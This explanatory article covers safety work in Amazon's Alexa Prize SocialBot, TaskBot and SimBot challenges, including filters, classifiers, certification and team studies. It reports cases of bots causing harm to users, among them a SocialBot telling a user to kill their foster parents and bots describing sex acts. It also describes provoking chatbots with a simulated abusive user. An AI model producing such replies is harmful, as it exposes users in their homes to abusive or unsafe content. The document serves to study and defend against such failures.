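# Dilek Hakkani-Tür and user safety in Amazon's Alexa Prize challenges

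## What was the Alexa Prize, and what did Dilek Hakkani-Tür do in it?

The Alexa Prize was a set of university competitions in conversational AI that Amazon ran around Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers. Teams of students wrote programs that could hold a conversation, and Amazon connected the programs to ordinary Alexa users who had asked for a chat, help with a recipe or a game with a robot. This gave the students a steady supply of strangers for their programs to talk to, which university laboratories seldom have. Because Amazon was letting software it had not written speak to its customers at home, it had to decide what a student's program must be able to do before the public could use it.

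Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist who works on spoken dialogue, was one of the prize's scientific leaders. She worked at Amazon Alexa AI from 2018 to 2023 and is now a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

### The three challenges

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize on 26 September 2016, according to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018). Its first competition, the SocialBot Grand Challenge, asked teams to build an agent that could chat about any popular topic. Amazon set the target at 20 minutes of coherent, engaging conversation and a rating of at least 4 out of 5 from the people it talked to. Sixteen teams took part in the first season. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, averaged a rating of 3.17 and a conversation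 length of 10 minutes and 22 seconds in the finals. For ordinary users in 2018, the same paper reports a median conversation length of 2 minutes and 18 seconds.

Both works are overview papers in which Amazon's own team describes one edition of a challenge and its results. Later overview papers show the audience growing much faster than the ratings. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) reports that users spent over 60,000 hours talking to SocialBots in 2018 and over 240,000 hours in the next edition. The best seven-day average rating at the end of that edition was 3.71. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a figure of 3.56 a year later. The volume matters for safety because even rare faults will recur. The third edition produced tens of millions of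 interactions, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 interactions would occur about 100 times in ten million.

Agichtein, Maarek and Rokhlenko, in *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge*, date the second competition to March 2021 and say that Amazon meant it to run for three years. A TaskBot guides a user through a recipe or a home-improvement job. Gottardi, Ipek and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, Let’s Work Together*, contrast TaskBots with assistants that book hotels and flights, which do the task themselves using details the user supplies. A TaskBot gives the user information to do the work, which can involve heat or blades.

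In the SimBot Challenge, an agent controls a robot in a simulated building according to a user's spoken instructions. Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize has a new home* gives 2021 as its launch year, while Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, give 2022. The year depends on which stage one counts as the launch. Applications opened in October 2021, an offline contest between the teams' models began in January 2022, and the general public first interacted with the robots that December. A SimBot can damage only simulated objects, but it can still say something offensive to a real person.

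### From a spoken request to a rating

In *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*, her foreword to the proceedings of the third SocialBot competition, Hakkani-Tür describes how a conversation works. A user says "Alexa, let's chat", and Alexa picks one of the competing SocialBots at random. Amazon's speech recognition converts the user's speech to text and sends it to the team's bot with confidence scores. The bot writes a reply, which may include markup for intonation, and Amazon's speech synthesis reads it aloud. This repeats until the user wants to stop.

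The students designed their own bots, but most settled on a similar structure. In the design Hu and colleagues describe, one component interprets what the user means, a dialogue manager directs the conversation, several generators each propose a reply, and a ranking step selects from the proposals. A safety check can therefore be applied to the user's sentence as it comes in and to the candidate reply before it goes out. Both checks work on text, so if the speech recogniser transcribes a harmless word as an obscene one, the check on the user's sentence receives the obscene word.

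When the user ends the conversation, Alexa asks, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" The user answers with one to five stars and can leave a spoken comment. Amazon passes both to the team.

TaskBot conversations worked similarly, but because real jobs take time, a user could pause halfway through, go to the shops and resume within seven days. At the end, Alexa asked how helpful the TaskBot had been, and then whether the user had finished the task. The SimBot cycle had more parts, which *Alexa, play with robot* (Shi, Ball and colleagues, 2023) describes. Amazon's system sent the team's model the user's words and a picture of what the robot could see. The model returned either actions, such as moving forward two steps, or a remark or question for the user. The simulator carried out the actions and streamed the scene to the user's screen, and after each turn the system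 checked whether the robot had reached its goal.

Shi and colleagues warn against comparing user ratings across the three challenges because Alexa asked a different question in each. It asked SocialBot users about talking to the bot again, TaskBot users about its helpfulness, and SimBot users about the interaction as a whole. The wording also limits how well the ratings measure safety, since a one-star rating might come from a user the bot insulted or from one it bored.

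### Classifiers and their errors

To catch bad sentences at the scale of millions, the teams needed classifiers, which are programs that sort sentences into categories such as offensive or not offensive. Amazon supplied several ready-made ones with CoBot, the software toolkit it gave to SocialBot and TaskBot teams. A safety classifier can miss an offensive sentence or flag a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a filter that flags more readily will catch more offensive sentences but also flag more harmless ones.

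Some invented numbers show how researchers measure this. Suppose that users say 1,000 sentences to a bot and that 50 of them are offensive. The classifier flags 60 sentences, and 40 of those really are offensive. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that deserved the flag: 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of offensive sentences that the classifier caught: 40 out of 50, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

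F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 here is about 73%. F1 is an average that stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Accuracy is a poor measure when offensive sentences are rare. In the same example, a program that never flags anything gets 950 of the 1,000 sentences right but misses all 50 offensive ones. Researchers can account for this by using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which gives the 50 offensive sentences as much weight as the 950 harmless ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the working classifier scores about 86, and the program that never flags anything scores about 49.

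Hu and colleagues admit that Amazon's classifier for offensive speech produced too many false positives in the Alexa Prize because it was too sensitive to words on a block list.

### From certification to public release

Every bot had to pass Amazon's certification test before anyone outside the project could use it. For the fifth SocialBot competition, Johnston and colleagues write, certification covered whether a bot could "appropriately filter and respond to inappropriate and sensitive topics". Users can bring up any subject with a SocialBot, so a team could not pass by keeping to safe ones. SimBot teams had a two-week certification period in October 2022, during which they had to revise their bots in response to Amazon's comments.

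Amazon also gave the TaskBot and SimBot teams a detailed report on their bots. Gottardi and colleagues and Shi and colleagues describe it in almost the same words, as an assessment of how well the bot functioned, how it handled inappropriate interactions and whether it could "maintain anonymity". They say only that it came before public launch, so it may have come before or after the test with employees described below.

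"Anonymity" probably means that the bot must not reveal which university built it, rather than privacy for users. Khatri and colleagues, Gabriel and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all explain that SocialBot teams had to stay anonymous in their conversations to keep the competition fair. Under the SimBot rules, Alexa likewise connected a user to a bot without naming the team.

Next came a beta test, in which Amazon employees talked to the bots. The bots then opened to Alexa users across the United States. This public launch came five weeks after the employee launch for the SocialBots of 2018 and 2019, two weeks after it for those of January 2021, and six weeks after it for the first TaskBots. The University of Michigan's *Alexa, Let’s Chat* describes the same sequence for one team. The Michigan students spent October 2019 preparing their SocialBot, Audrey, for certification, employees tried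 it in November, and customers first used it in December.

Amazon's official rules for the SimBot Challenge state some of this as conditions. Those rules apply only to that challenge and do not establish what SocialBot or TaskBot teams agreed to.

- Amazon "may" set criteria that a bot must meet before it leaves the employee test, among them a minimum average rating, reliable uptime and the ability to filter offensive content. It may hold back a bot that falls short, and it may require a bot to go on meeting the criteria after release.
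- A SimBot may not ask users for any personal data.
- Teams must clear questionable or controversial content with Amazon before they deploy it.
- Amazon will disqualify a SimBot that causes "any harm", and Amazon alone judges whether it has.

Disqualification is mandatory once Amazon finds harm, but the rules don't define "harm." Amazon only reserved the right to demand an offensive-content filter, and the rules set no threshold for it, such as a minimum precision or recall or a number of test sentences.

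Safety also counted for little in the scoring. A team had to be safe enough to enter and stay in the competition, but being safer than the other teams brought no obvious advantage. Amazon ranked SimBots by a weighted average of user ratings, task success and efficiency. In the third SocialBot competition, the three bots with the best user ratings advanced to the finals automatically. Amazon then added two more, partly for the "appropriateness" of their responses, but researchers in this field often use that word to mean that a reply fits the conversation, not that it is decent.

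### Hakkani-Tür's part

Hakkani-Tür had long worked in industrial speech research before joining Amazon. Her University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign faculty profile, *Dilek Hakkani-Tur*, lists posts at AT&T Labs, the International Computer Science Institute, Microsoft Research and Google Research before her five years at Alexa AI, where she was a senior principal scientist. It credits her and her team with language models that drew on outside knowledge and that SocialBots used in conversations with real users.

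The profile also contains the strongest claim about her role in the prize, that she "designed the Alexa Prize Simbot Challenge". A faculty profile is not independent evidence, since its subject has usually supplied or approved the text, but the claim has some support elsewhere. The offline phase of the SimBot Challenge used TEACh, a collection of recorded sessions in which one person directs another through household tasks in a simulator, and Hakkani-Tür is listed last among the nine authors on the paper that introduced it. Even if she designed the challenge, she may not have run it. In its announcement of the SimBot results, Amazon Science gives the title "head of Alexa AI Prize" to Reza Ghanadan, another senior principal scientist.

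Hakkani-Tür's own views are clearest in the introductions she signed for three volumes of SocialBot proceedings. In the 2020 foreword, she argues that research on conversation lacks data from real interactions with users, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to evaluate open-ended conversation automatically. She thinks the prize helps with both problems because it connects students' systems to millions of people and collects a rating with each conversation. She had made the same case two years earlier in *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings* (Hakkani-Tür, 2018), which points out that most previous studies relied on typed exchanges, offline data or paid crowd workers. The Michigan team's experience supports her point about reaching users. Jurgens, one of its researchers, told the University of Michigan that a laboratory recruiting on its own might find a few hundred people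 to chat with a bot, and that the prize brought in at least that many every day.

Safety hardly comes up in these texts. The 2020 foreword mentions sensitive content detection once, in a list of tools Amazon gave to teams, between topic detection and software for evaluating conversations. It appears the same way in the 2018 text and in Hakkani-Tür (2021), in *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV*. None of the three discusses how a bot might harm a user. Forewords to technical volumes are short and ceremonial, so it would be unfair to conclude much from this, but these texts cannot support a claim that user safety was Hakkani-Tür's particular cause.

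Hakkani-Tür seems to have had a smaller role in the TaskBot side of the prize. Agichtein, Maarek and Rokhlenko, who signed the foreword to the first TaskBot proceedings, worked for Alexa Shopping. Hakkani-Tür is an author of the first TaskBot overview paper but not of the second, *Advancing conversational task assistance*. All eight overview papers are listed below with their authors.

| Edition | Open to the public | Overview paper | Hakkani-Tür among the authors |
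|---|---|---|---|
| SocialBot 1 | 2017 | Ram and colleagues | No; she joined Amazon in 2018 |
| SocialBot 2 | May 2018 | Khatri and colleagues | Yes, one of 22 |
| SocialBot 3 | December 2019 | Gabriel and colleagues | Yes, last of 17 |
| SocialBot 4 | January 2021 | Hu and colleagues | Yes, last of 35 |
| SocialBot 5 | 2023 | Johnston and colleagues | Yes, one of 31 |
| TaskBot 1 | November 2021 | Gottardi and colleagues | Yes, one of 30 |
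| TaskBot 2 | May 2023 | *Advancing conversational task assistance* | No |
| SimBot 1 | December 2022 | Shi and colleagues | Yes, one of 42 |

In computer science, the senior scientist is often listed last among a paper's authors, so her position in 2020 and 2021 is consistent with her having led the research behind the SocialBots. Amazon's *Alexa Prize* website also lists a video under her name and title, beside one for Maarek.

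None of this shows who chose a given safety measure. A paper with 30 or 40 authors reports what a department did, and its author list does not show who wrote the certification test, picked the words on the block list or decided how long employees should try a bot first. Shi and colleagues thank a team outside the research group, Alexa Developer Experience and Customer Trust, for certifying the SimBots.

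## How did the SocialBot Challenge deal with offensive talk?

SocialBots faced two problems with offensive talk. Users swore at them, made sexual remarks and expressed prejudices, and the bots needed good replies. The bots also produced offensive sentences of their own, because many of them took their replies, or the data they learned from, off the internet, so they needed a way to block those sentences. The two problems overlap when a bot agrees with an abusive user, since even a mild "I think so too" can be offensive in reply to a prejudiced remark.

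### What went wrong in public

Reuters reported the best-known failures. In *'Kill your foster parents'*, Dastin (2018) reported that a SocialBot had said this to a user in 2017. The user called it "a whole new level of creepy" in a review on Amazon's website. According to people familiar with Amazon's investigation, the bot had repeated a Reddit post without its context.

Other bots talked about sex acts and dog defecation. A team from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland found that its bot developed a nasty personality after training on Reddit comments. The students added guardrails to keep it off risky subjects, but the team's leader told Dastin that it still read a customer the Wikipedia entry on masturbation. Another bot described intercourse with words such as "deeper", which no list of obscene words would contain. Cleaning up the training data could solve only part of the problem, because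 the Wikipedia entry was presumably inoffensive as text but unsuitable to read aloud to a customer, and "deeper" was vulgar only in context.

Amazon declined to discuss specific cases. It told Reuters that they were "quite rare" given the millions of customers who had used the bots, but gave no rate. In Vice's *Amazon's Alexa Told Someone to Kill Your Foster Parents*, a spokesperson suggested "accidental ingestion" of material from the internet as a cause. Rohit Prasad, then head scientist of Alexa AI, told Dastin, "We are mostly reacting at this stage". Three people familiar with the matter said that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, had occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot. One of them said that Bezos had also approved using customers as test subjects, and that Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders to improve Alexa faster.

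The Reuters report also describes a security breach, which a filter for offensive language could not address. In July 2018 Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had compromised a student bot and a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of the bot's conversations, which did not include users' names. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it. The company said the attack had not affected its internal systems or any data that could identify customers.

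### From a word list to a trained classifier

In the first competition, Amazon relied mainly on a list of banned words. *Conversational AI* describes a system that monitored the bots' replies for profane or offensive content and switched off any bot that produced it. The bot's team then had to fix the fault, and the bot stayed offline for at least six hours. If a user brought up sex, the bots were supposed to suggest another topic. The overview paper says that offensive replies remained infrequent, but again gives no figure.

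A word list has an awkward weakness, which Khatri and colleagues describe in their account of the 2018 competition. If Amazon added words like "ugly" and "devil", the list flagged harmless sentences, and if it left them out, the list missed offensive ones. Amazon therefore trained a classifier. It needed millions of labelled examples, far more than people could label by hand, so it produced the labels automatically in two stages:

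1. Amazon counted how often words from a list of about 800 offensive terms appeared in different internet forums, and ranked the forums accordingly.
2. A simpler classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity, picked out the comments it was most confident about. This gave 10 million sensitive comments and 10 million harmless ones.

Amazon used these 20 million comments to train a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence both forwards and backwards. On 6,000 sentences from the Alexa Prize, it reached an F1 of 95.5, compared with 63.0 for the word list alone. A simpler version that used the word list to gather its training data still scored 92.0, because the list was good at identifying offensive forums even though it classified single sentences poorly.

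The category "sensitive" was wider than "offensive". Khatri and colleagues count it as a success that the classifier flagged a remark calling Santa Claus a lie and another naming Jerusalem as Israel's capital. It makes sense to stop a bot from saying either in a stranger's home, but a bot will seem evasive if it treats them like abuse when a user says them.

Despite its high score, the classifier could also raise many false alarms in use. If it got 4% of offensive sentences and 4% of harmless ones wrong, in line with its reported accuracy of 96%, the effect would depend on how many sentences were offensive. With 50 offensive sentences out of 1,000, it would catch 48 and wrongly flag 38 harmless ones, so about 44% of its flags would be mistaken.

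Several teams built their own checks in 2018. Eve's team sorted offensive words into three groups: blatantly offensive words, words that often appear near offensive language, and words that might upset a particular user. Eve would discuss the last group only with the user's permission. Tartan's team trained a classifier on the scores that Reddit gives to controversial comments. Heriot-Watt's students labelled real Alexa Prize conversations for their bot, Alana, and had it change the subject when it detected abuse.

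Gabriel and colleagues note that Amazon supplied a sensitive-content model again for the third competition. By the fourth, its classifier combined the BiLSTM with the block list, which had caused many false positives. Hu and colleagues describe the replacement, built on RoBERTa, a language model that was trained on a large body of text and can be adapted with a smaller set of labelled examples. They looked for sentences in SocialBot logs that people had labelled offensive but the model had missed, and retrained it on them. This raised its F-measure by 6% on Wikipedia comments. For SocialBot conversations, they report only a "significant boost".

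### The 2023 classifier, step by step

For the fifth competition, Amazon offered teams an updated service, which Johnston and colleagues describe. When a bot sent it a sentence, the service checked for offensive language by combining a RoBERTa classifier with a keyword list, and for personal information by using another keyword list. It returned the two results in separate fields, so a bot could treat "my address is..." differently from an insult.

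Teams mostly ran the service on the user's words to decide how to handle them, and on the bot's draft reply to discard it if it was unsuitable.

The personal-information check was probably the cruder of the two. Keyword matching can catch a phrase that usually introduces an address, but it will struggle with a street name on its own. Amazon had paid some attention to the issue since the first competition, when it assessed in its reports to teams before public launch whether bots protected both users' anonymity and their own. The "anonymity" that Amazon assessed in later competitions may therefore have included that of users.

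Johnston and colleagues give no scores for either check, although they publish precision and recall for a tool that detects when a bot contradicts itself. The overview papers therefore do not show whether the 2023 classifier was better than the 2018 one on Alexa conversations. As far as the papers describe them, both classifiers judged sentences one at a time, which leaves the "deeper" problem unsolved.

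### How often did a model's own replies need filtering?

Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues (2023), the Czech Technical University team behind a bot called Alquist, tried to measure this. In *Alquist 5.0*, they had ChatGPT play a badly behaved user and talk to four off-the-shelf conversational models (two versions of DialoGPT and two of BlenderBot 3) for 1,000 turns. They then ran the replies through classifiers trained on four collections of hateful, offensive or biased text.

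On average, the classifiers flagged between 9.0% and 21.4% of a model's replies. The larger version of each model did slightly worse than the smaller one, perhaps because small models give blander answers. The choice of classifier mattered more, with one flagging 32.5% of the larger DialoGPT's replies and another flagging 11.5%.

People then checked the flagged replies and judged 32% of them to be false positives. Out of 1,000 replies, the classifiers would flag 100 to 200, of which about a third would be harmless and roughly 67 to 133 unsafe. The real number of unsafe replies would be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged replies for offences the classifiers had missed. These figures come from deliberately provoking general-purpose models, so they are not an estimate of what Alexa users heard from Alquist, which had filters and much scripted dialogue.

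For their own bot, Kobza and colleagues combined classifiers with a list of unsafe words and phrases. If all the classifiers judged a sentence safe with an average confidence above 80%, the bot accepted it. If the average was below 80%, the bot used the list to decide. (The paper's term for this figure is "accuracy", but this seems to mean confidence.) The combination raised F1 on all four collections by 3 to 9 points.

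That looks like the opposite of Amazon's experience, since Hu and colleagues had blamed their block list for false positives. The difference may be that Alquist consulted its list only when its classifiers had low confidence, so an innocent sentence containing a listed word could still pass if they classified it as safe with high confidence. But the team doesn't report whether the gain in F1, which reflects both kinds of error, came from fewer false positives or fewer false negatives.

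The students also gave one of their language models instructions that described it as family friendly and included the sentence "Do not write offensive responses, you must be friendly." They still ran the profanity check on its output.

### Teaching by example: Hakkani-Tür's research

Filters adapt slowly because when users discover a new way to provoke a bot, somebody has to collect examples and retrain the filter. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested a way to avoid this in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*. Hakkani-Tür is the last of the paper's eight authors, and Nicholas Meade, the first, did the work as an intern at Amazon Alexa AI. The paper is a more direct contribution to dialogue safety on her part than the overview papers, where she is one of many authors.

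The method uses in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without retraining. If a user makes a sexist remark, the system searches a collection of 42,000 conversations for ones where somebody responded well to similar remarks. It places up to ten of them before the current conversation, and the model uses them as examples when it writes the next reply. A developer can add good examples to the collection to deal with a new kind of provocation.

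Meade and colleagues tested this on open language models and public collections of conversations, not on Alexa users. Without examples, a model with 6.7 billion parameters replied safely to about 63% of the provocations in one collection and 58% in another, according to an automatic classifier. More examples generally made replies safer. In the first collection, which came from the same source as the examples, choosing similar conversations worked better than choosing them at random. In the second, choosing them by shared words was not clearly better than choosing at random, possibly because each test was a single sentence with few words to match.

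People also compared a larger model's replies with and without the examples. In the first collection, they judged the replies with examples more "prosocial" 71% of the time and those without 9% of the time; the rest were ties. In the second, the figures were 57% and 14%.

The results on engagingness are mixed, although the paper says that these gains did not make the replies less engaging. People found the plain version more engaging in the first collection, by 46% to 35%, but the version with examples more engaging in the second, by 54% to 27%. The replies also became more alike, and the longer input takes more computing time. Both matter for a SocialBot, whose users can leave whenever they are bored.

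In 2026, researchers were still working on the trade-off between safety and usefulness, a broader form of the one Amazon faced with its block list. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites work by Meade and colleagues as one of several methods that make a language model safer by changing the text it reads before answering, such as by adding a safety reminder to its instructions. The paper extends this idea to models that reason before they answer, which can write useful context for themselves.

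### Change the subject, or let the user talk?

All these tools can detect when a user says something offensive, but they don't determine how the bot should respond. Two Alexa Prize teams reached different conclusions about that.

Stanford's team estimated that more than 10% of conversations with its bot, Chirpy Cardinal, contained profanity and overtly offensive language. In research presented in 2021, the students compared several types of reply on live users. The bot might decline to discuss the remark, change the subject, use the person's name, ask why they had said it, express sympathy or criticise the remark. The students mainly measured how many conversations contained another offensive remark after the bot's reply.

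Changing the subject was the most effective response to offensive talk. Replies such as "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" cut repeat offences by as much as 53% compared with replies that did not redirect the user. Adding the user's name to a redirection reduced repeat offences by about another 6%. Sympathy reduced them by 3%, and criticism made no significant difference. Asking users why they had made an offensive remark was meant to make them reflect, but it increased repeat offences by 3%.

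Estecha-Garitagoitia, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, who built Thaurus at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, objected to this kind of reply in *THAURUS*. They had read conversations in which bots refused to continue, and found that many users weren't attacking the bot. These users were swearing about someone else, or wanted to give an opinion without asking for the bot's. A user who complains about a boss and gets a question about musicians may reasonably feel ignored.

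The students therefore based a module on ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by encouraging people to keep talking. One classifier detected toxic language. A second sorted remarks into neutral, controversial or sexual, and identified whether the user was addressing the bot. It classified 93.2% of about 300 test sentences correctly. The module then let users express their views while the bot avoided giving its own.

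Conversations with the module received an average rating of 3.328, against 2.949 for those without it. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues call this a clear advantage, but they don't report assigning users at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Longer conversations, for example, give the module more chances to appear, and in the team's data they also tend to get higher ratings. Johnston and colleagues describe the comparison as covering cases where the module would have been triggered, which would make it fairer, but the team doesn't report limiting the group without the module in this way.

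The paper also doesn't report how many conversations each group had. Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 1.4 and 1.5, so a gap of 0.38 could easily be due to chance if each group had 50 conversations, but almost certainly not if each had 1,000. Even then, the groups might not be comparable.

The two studies also measure different things. Stanford's students avoided user ratings because they wanted a more direct measure of whether a reply stopped the abuse. The Thaurus approach would probably look bad on that measure, since inviting someone to continue an angry rant is likely to bring more swearing. The Thaurus team cared whether people felt heard, and a higher rating is some evidence that they did, but it isn't evidence that they behaved better.

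It seems likely to me that both teams are partly right, because they had different users in mind.

Redirection suits someone who insults the bot for fun, while a patient reply suits someone who swears because they are upset about something else. The classifier that identifies the target of a remark may be the most useful part of the Thaurus design, because the bot has to tell these users apart to choose the right response.

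Redirection has another drawback that neither measure would detect. Stanford's team warns that because most voice assistants have a female voice by default, politely sidestepping abuse may reinforce stereotypes about how women should respond to it. The team cites, among other work, a 2019 study in which Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt had crowd workers evaluate different responses to abuse. A user can therefore make fewer offensive remarks in one conversation and still learn something undesirable about how to treat people.

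## How did TaskBot and SimBot deal with dangerous requests?

An offensive remark from a SocialBot does harm when the user hears it, while a TaskBot's instructions can do harm when the user follows them, which may involve a circular saw or hot oil. Dangerous instructions can also be polite, so a filter for offensive language would probably not block an explanation of how to make a gun.

A user may ask how to do something dangerous, or may ask for an ordinary recipe and get a dangerous answer, such as a substitute ingredient that contains nuts. Most of the safety work that Amazon and the teams published deals with dangerous requests.

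Many users did not carry out the task. *Advancing conversational task assistance* reports that the average session in the second TaskBot Challenge lasted just under five minutes, which suggests that people looked through the longer tasks without finishing them in one sitting. This limited how many people a bad instruction could hurt, but a bot could not predict which users would follow it.

### Word lists in the first challenge

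In the first TaskBot Challenge, every team built its own harm classifier. Gottardi and colleagues write that these ranged from simple word patterns to transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

Ohio State University's TacoBot used one of the simpler methods. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that the competition rules made the team reject dangerous tasks, which could hurt users or damage their property, and "professional" tasks, which called for legal, medical or financial knowledge. TacoBot compared each request with a list of keywords from Amazon and with more than 10,000 article titles that the students had labelled themselves, taken from wikiHow, which supplied the challenge's home-improvement tasks. TacoBot ended the session if a request matched a dangerous task, and steered the user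 towards something else if it matched a professional one.

The students give no error rates for this check. In their work on search, they found that matching shared words often returned the wrong wikiHow article, because wikiHow titles are long and thorough, while users tend to make short requests in their own words. A safety check based on matching words would probably miss dangerous requests for the same reason.

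Some bots also gave warnings. Gottardi and colleagues include a sample conversation in which a TaskBot tells the user to be careful with tools and adds, "Remember, safety first!" The recipe is for rolled ice cream, and its first step is to whisk cream, condensed milk and salt. Such a warning is easy to add, but users who hear it before every recipe may not listen when the next step involves boiling sugar.

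### Amazon's classifier for the second challenge

For the second challenge, Amazon added a ready-made Harmful and Unauthorized Task Classifier to CoBot. It sorted each request into one of six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A legitimate request to a TaskBot | "How to build a closet?" |
| Harmful | Danger to a person or property | "How can I make a gun?" |
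| Legal | Legal matters | "What is child custody?" |
| Medical | Medical matters | "Is it safe to take ibuprofen when pregnant?" |
| Financial | Financial matters | "What is long term care insurance?" |
| Suicide | Possible suicidal intentions | A question about ending one's own life |

Amazon did not allow TaskBots to give legal, medical or financial advice, even in response to questions that weren't dangerous, such as one about child custody. If a user seemed suicidal, Amazon required them to respond with a suicide prevention helpline instead of simply turning the user away.

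To train the classifier, Amazon's researchers wrote a few examples for each category by hand, then expanded this set to about 10,000 by generating similar ones. The classifier scored about 92.7 macro-F1 on held-out examples, but 57 on real user requests from 1 to 17 November 2022 that the researchers had labelled.

The November requests came before the ten competing TaskBots opened to the public in May 2023. The requests may have gone to a TaskBot that Amazon ran itself to test ideas, which had real users by that December.

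Hakkani-Tür's connection with this work is unclear. She is not an author of the published overview paper. However, *Multi-Modal Augmentation for Large Language Models with Applications to Task-Oriented Dialogues*, by Samarinas, Promthaw and colleagues on one of the competing teams, cites what looks like an earlier version with a different title and her name in the author list. Even if she was an author of a draft, she may not have worked on the classifier.

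### Why the score fell to 57

Amazon reports an F1 of 97 for good requests and 67 for financial ones. Macro-F1 weighs every category equally, so if Amazon counted all six, their scores must add up to 6 × 57 = 342, which leaves 178 for the other four:

(342 − 97 − 67) ÷ 4 = 44.5

The classifier did well on the requests that users made most often, but on average it did poorly on harmful, legal, medical and suicide-related ones. The November sample contained only 7 harmful requests, 4 legal ones and 1 related to suicide.

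The drop may have happened because real users don't talk like the examples in the training set, but the rarity of harmful requests could also have caused much of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier catches six out of every seven harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it catches about 429 harmful requests and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 on the harmful category of about 92. In 1,000 real requests, of which only 7 are harmful, it still catches six out of seven but raises about 10 false alarms. Most of its alarms are now false, so its F1 falls to about 52.

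So the fall from 92.7 to 57 does not prove that the classifier missed many dangerous requests. Amazon could have settled the question by publishing precision and recall for each category.

Even those figures would have been of little use for suicide, because with one example, recall can only be 0% or 100%. A classifier that misses half of all suicidal requests would have an even chance of scoring 100%. That one request also has a large effect on the average. If the classifier missed it, the harmful, legal and medical categories must have averaged about 59 to produce the overall score. If it caught the request and raised no false alarms for suicide, they must have averaged 26.

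A useful test needs far more examples. To be 95% confident that a classifier catches at least 95% of suicidal requests, a researcher would have to see it catch 59 in a row. The overview paper doesn't describe a second test, though Amazon could have collected more examples later in the competition, when it began to advertise the TaskBots on Echo screens. Daily traffic rose to about 1,000 times its level at the same stage of the first challenge. If dangerous requests rose in proportion, the classifier's reliability became both more important and easier to measure.

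### What the teams built themselves

Some teams used Amazon's classifier, and others replaced it or added to it. Virginia Tech's students wanted to use a large language model for their bot, PLAN-Bot, but it took about 0.75 seconds to classify a request, which they considered too slow for conversation. Tabassum, Wahed and colleagues (2023), in *PLAN-Bot*, describe how they used the large model to train a smaller one:

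1. They collected task titles from wikiHow.
2. They gave the large model a definition of a harmful task and some examples, such as setting a house on fire, and asked it to reason step by step about each title. It labelled 1,113 titles harmful and 111,264 harmless.
3. They trained RoBERTa on 90% of these labels and tested it on the rest.

The small model caught 89% of the harmful titles in the test, missing about 12 out of 111. However, the large model supplied the labels, so the figure measures agreement between the two models, and a dangerous title that the large model labelled harmless would not count as a miss. The team does not report precision. If the small model wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless titles, more than half of its flags would have been mistakes.

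The definition was also broad enough to cover deep-frying and most work with a saw, because it counted a task as harmful if doing it badly or without precautions could injure someone. The large model labelled only about 1% of titles harmful, so it must have applied the definition much more narrowly than it was worded.

Tabassum and colleagues credit their safety classifier with keeping PLAN-Bot online for more than 98% of the semifinal period. They don't explain the connection, but it would make sense if Amazon took TaskBots offline for unsafe replies, as it had done with offensive SocialBots in the first competition. Uptime is still a weak measure of safety, because it also depends on software faults, and a bot can stay online while giving bad advice that nobody notices.

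The University of Massachusetts Amherst's team used a language model, GPT-3.5, to screen recipes and home-improvement jobs before adding them to the database of its bot, MarunaBot. The model removed dangerous tasks and any that gave medical, legal or financial advice. The finished database contained 81,593 tasks. A check like this can use a slow model because no user is waiting, and the removed tasks can't reach users if the bot only reads out tasks from its database.

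The protection is weaker when a bot writes its own instructions. In the same challenge, if TWIZ, the bot from NOVA University in Lisbon, found no suitable existing recipe, it used a language model to invent one from the ingredients the user had at home. The University of Glasgow's team, GRILL, also generated tasks, and people checked them for consistency and quality. Amazon's overview mentions no such check on the TWIZ recipes.

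MarunaBot also sorted what users said into categories, including dangerous tasks and suicide attempts. Samarinas and colleagues compared FlanT5-XL, a language model they had trained for the job, with GPT-4, which they gave only instructions and examples. All figures are percentages.

| Category | FlanT5-XL precision | FlanT5-XL recall | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous task | 67 | 80 | 83 | 25 |
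| Suicide attempt | 83 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Legal advice | 88 | 70 | 100 | 25 |
| Financial advice | 74 | 85 | 86 | 95 |

GPT-4 missed three quarters of the dangerous tasks, and both models missed at least 40% of the suicide attempts. The test had only 785 examples for more than 30 categories, or roughly 20 each, so the percentages are imprecise. A miss also didn't always lead to a dangerous answer, since the model might have put the request in another category the bot would refuse, such as illegal actions.

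The bot that users spoke to combined hand-written rules with several models. For infrequent categories, it used GPT-4's answer if it arrived within four seconds, because the team had found GPT-4 more robust in practice. Dangerous tasks were probably among those categories. If so, unless a rule caught the request first, the bot relied on GPT-4, even though it had missed more dangerous tasks in the test than the other model.

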